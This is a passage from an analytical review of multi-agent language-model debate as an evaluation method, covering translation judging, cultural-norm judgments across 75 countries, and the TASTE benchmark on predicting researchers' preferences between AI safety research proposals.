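The baselines also explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues started from a kappa of 0.571, which left many errors for debate to correct, and they compared debate mainly with other systems built on small models. ChatEval's gains shrank to one question when it was compared with an average of several samples. Song and colleagues' neutral single judge was already better than their strict one, so a debate that included the strict judge started at a disadvantage.

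Judging a translation also involves both fact and taste, since a reader can point to a mistranslated word but may only have a preference about style. In 2025, Feng, Su and colleagues introduced M-MAD, which divides translation quality into separate dimensions, holds a debate on each, and combines the results. They reported that it performed better than earlier language-model judges of translation. Some of that improvement may come from scoring the dimensions separately, which a single judge could also do, so the comparison doesn't show how much the debate added.

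### Judgments that depend on culture

Some cultural judgments depend on knowing a local norm, not just on opinion. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model had to decide whether a character's behaviour followed the country's norm, broke it, or did neither.

Including the relevant norm in the prompt helped the models more than any conversation did. It raised average accuracy from 48.6 to 66.9 per cent across seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All the later comparisons used prompts with the norm.

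In the debates, two small models gave their first verdicts separately, exchanged feedback once and decided again. If they still disagreed, the larger Gemma-2-27B read the discussion and chose. Averaged over all 21 pairs, the small models' own accuracy rose to 71.7 per cent after the exchange, compared with 68.9 per cent after they reread and reflected on their own answers. Peer feedback seems to have helped more than rereading here, whereas rereading usually did better in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study.

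Gemma-2-27B's decisions raised the final average to 76.3 per cent. But the same model scored 79.2 per cent when it judged every story alone and 80.1 after reflecting on its own answer. Only two of the 21 pairs beat 79.2, both by half a point. None of the four methods that Ki and colleagues compared had the larger model settle the first disagreements without discussion, so some of the gain at the last step may not come from debate.

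Debate slightly reduced the differences in accuracy between cultures. Relative to accuracy for English-speaking countries, the average across eight groups of countries was 96.0 per cent with a single small model, 97.2 per cent after debate and 96.4 per cent with Gemma-2-27B alone. These labels assign each country one norm, so they cannot show whether a panel represents disagreements within a country.

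### When single judges are near chance

Some judgments are hard even for specialists, and no written rule settles them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and was strongly confident. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

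Nineteen models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, but with so few pairs a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Voting would help little here. Even if five judges were each right 60 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right only 68 per cent of the time, still less often than the researchers. Models that share errors would gain less.

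Models probably share errors on this kind of task. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, then asked them to choose what to study next. The models' choices often differed from the human authors' plans, and different models shared some of those preferences. Trehan and Chopra do not assume the human authors were right, so the models' choices may have been reasonable. But agreement among the models would be weak evidence that researchers would agree with them.

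The models in *TASTE* all gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its research question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs from different questions, but its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question. Voting among copies of a model would make such a shared mistake more certain. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, a gain that no aggregation rule could have produced.

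Of the five models in that test, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning effort both when comparing pairs of proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at its lowest effort to 60 per cent at its highest. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to guess which techniques a particular researcher liked, instead of learning what makes a proposal good.

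The researchers in *TASTE* discussed their scores in pairs, but the paper does not test debate between models. Baig and colleagues measured whether each researcher's preference agreed with those of two colleagues from a different pair, which is a better test than whether the two who had talked agreed afterwards. Across all preferences, agreement was 53 per cent before discussion and 49 per cent after. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, although the 68 per cent is based on only 65 comparisons. The published improvement from 53 to 68 per cent therefore combines the effects of discussion and of discarding the less confident answers.

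Discussion helped researchers with some mistakes that another person could point out, such as misreading a proposal. A debate panel could also correct a misreading. But it cannot work out which research direction will succeed if none of its members knows, and judges whose accuracy is near chance would also struggle to recognise the right argument if one of them happened to make it.
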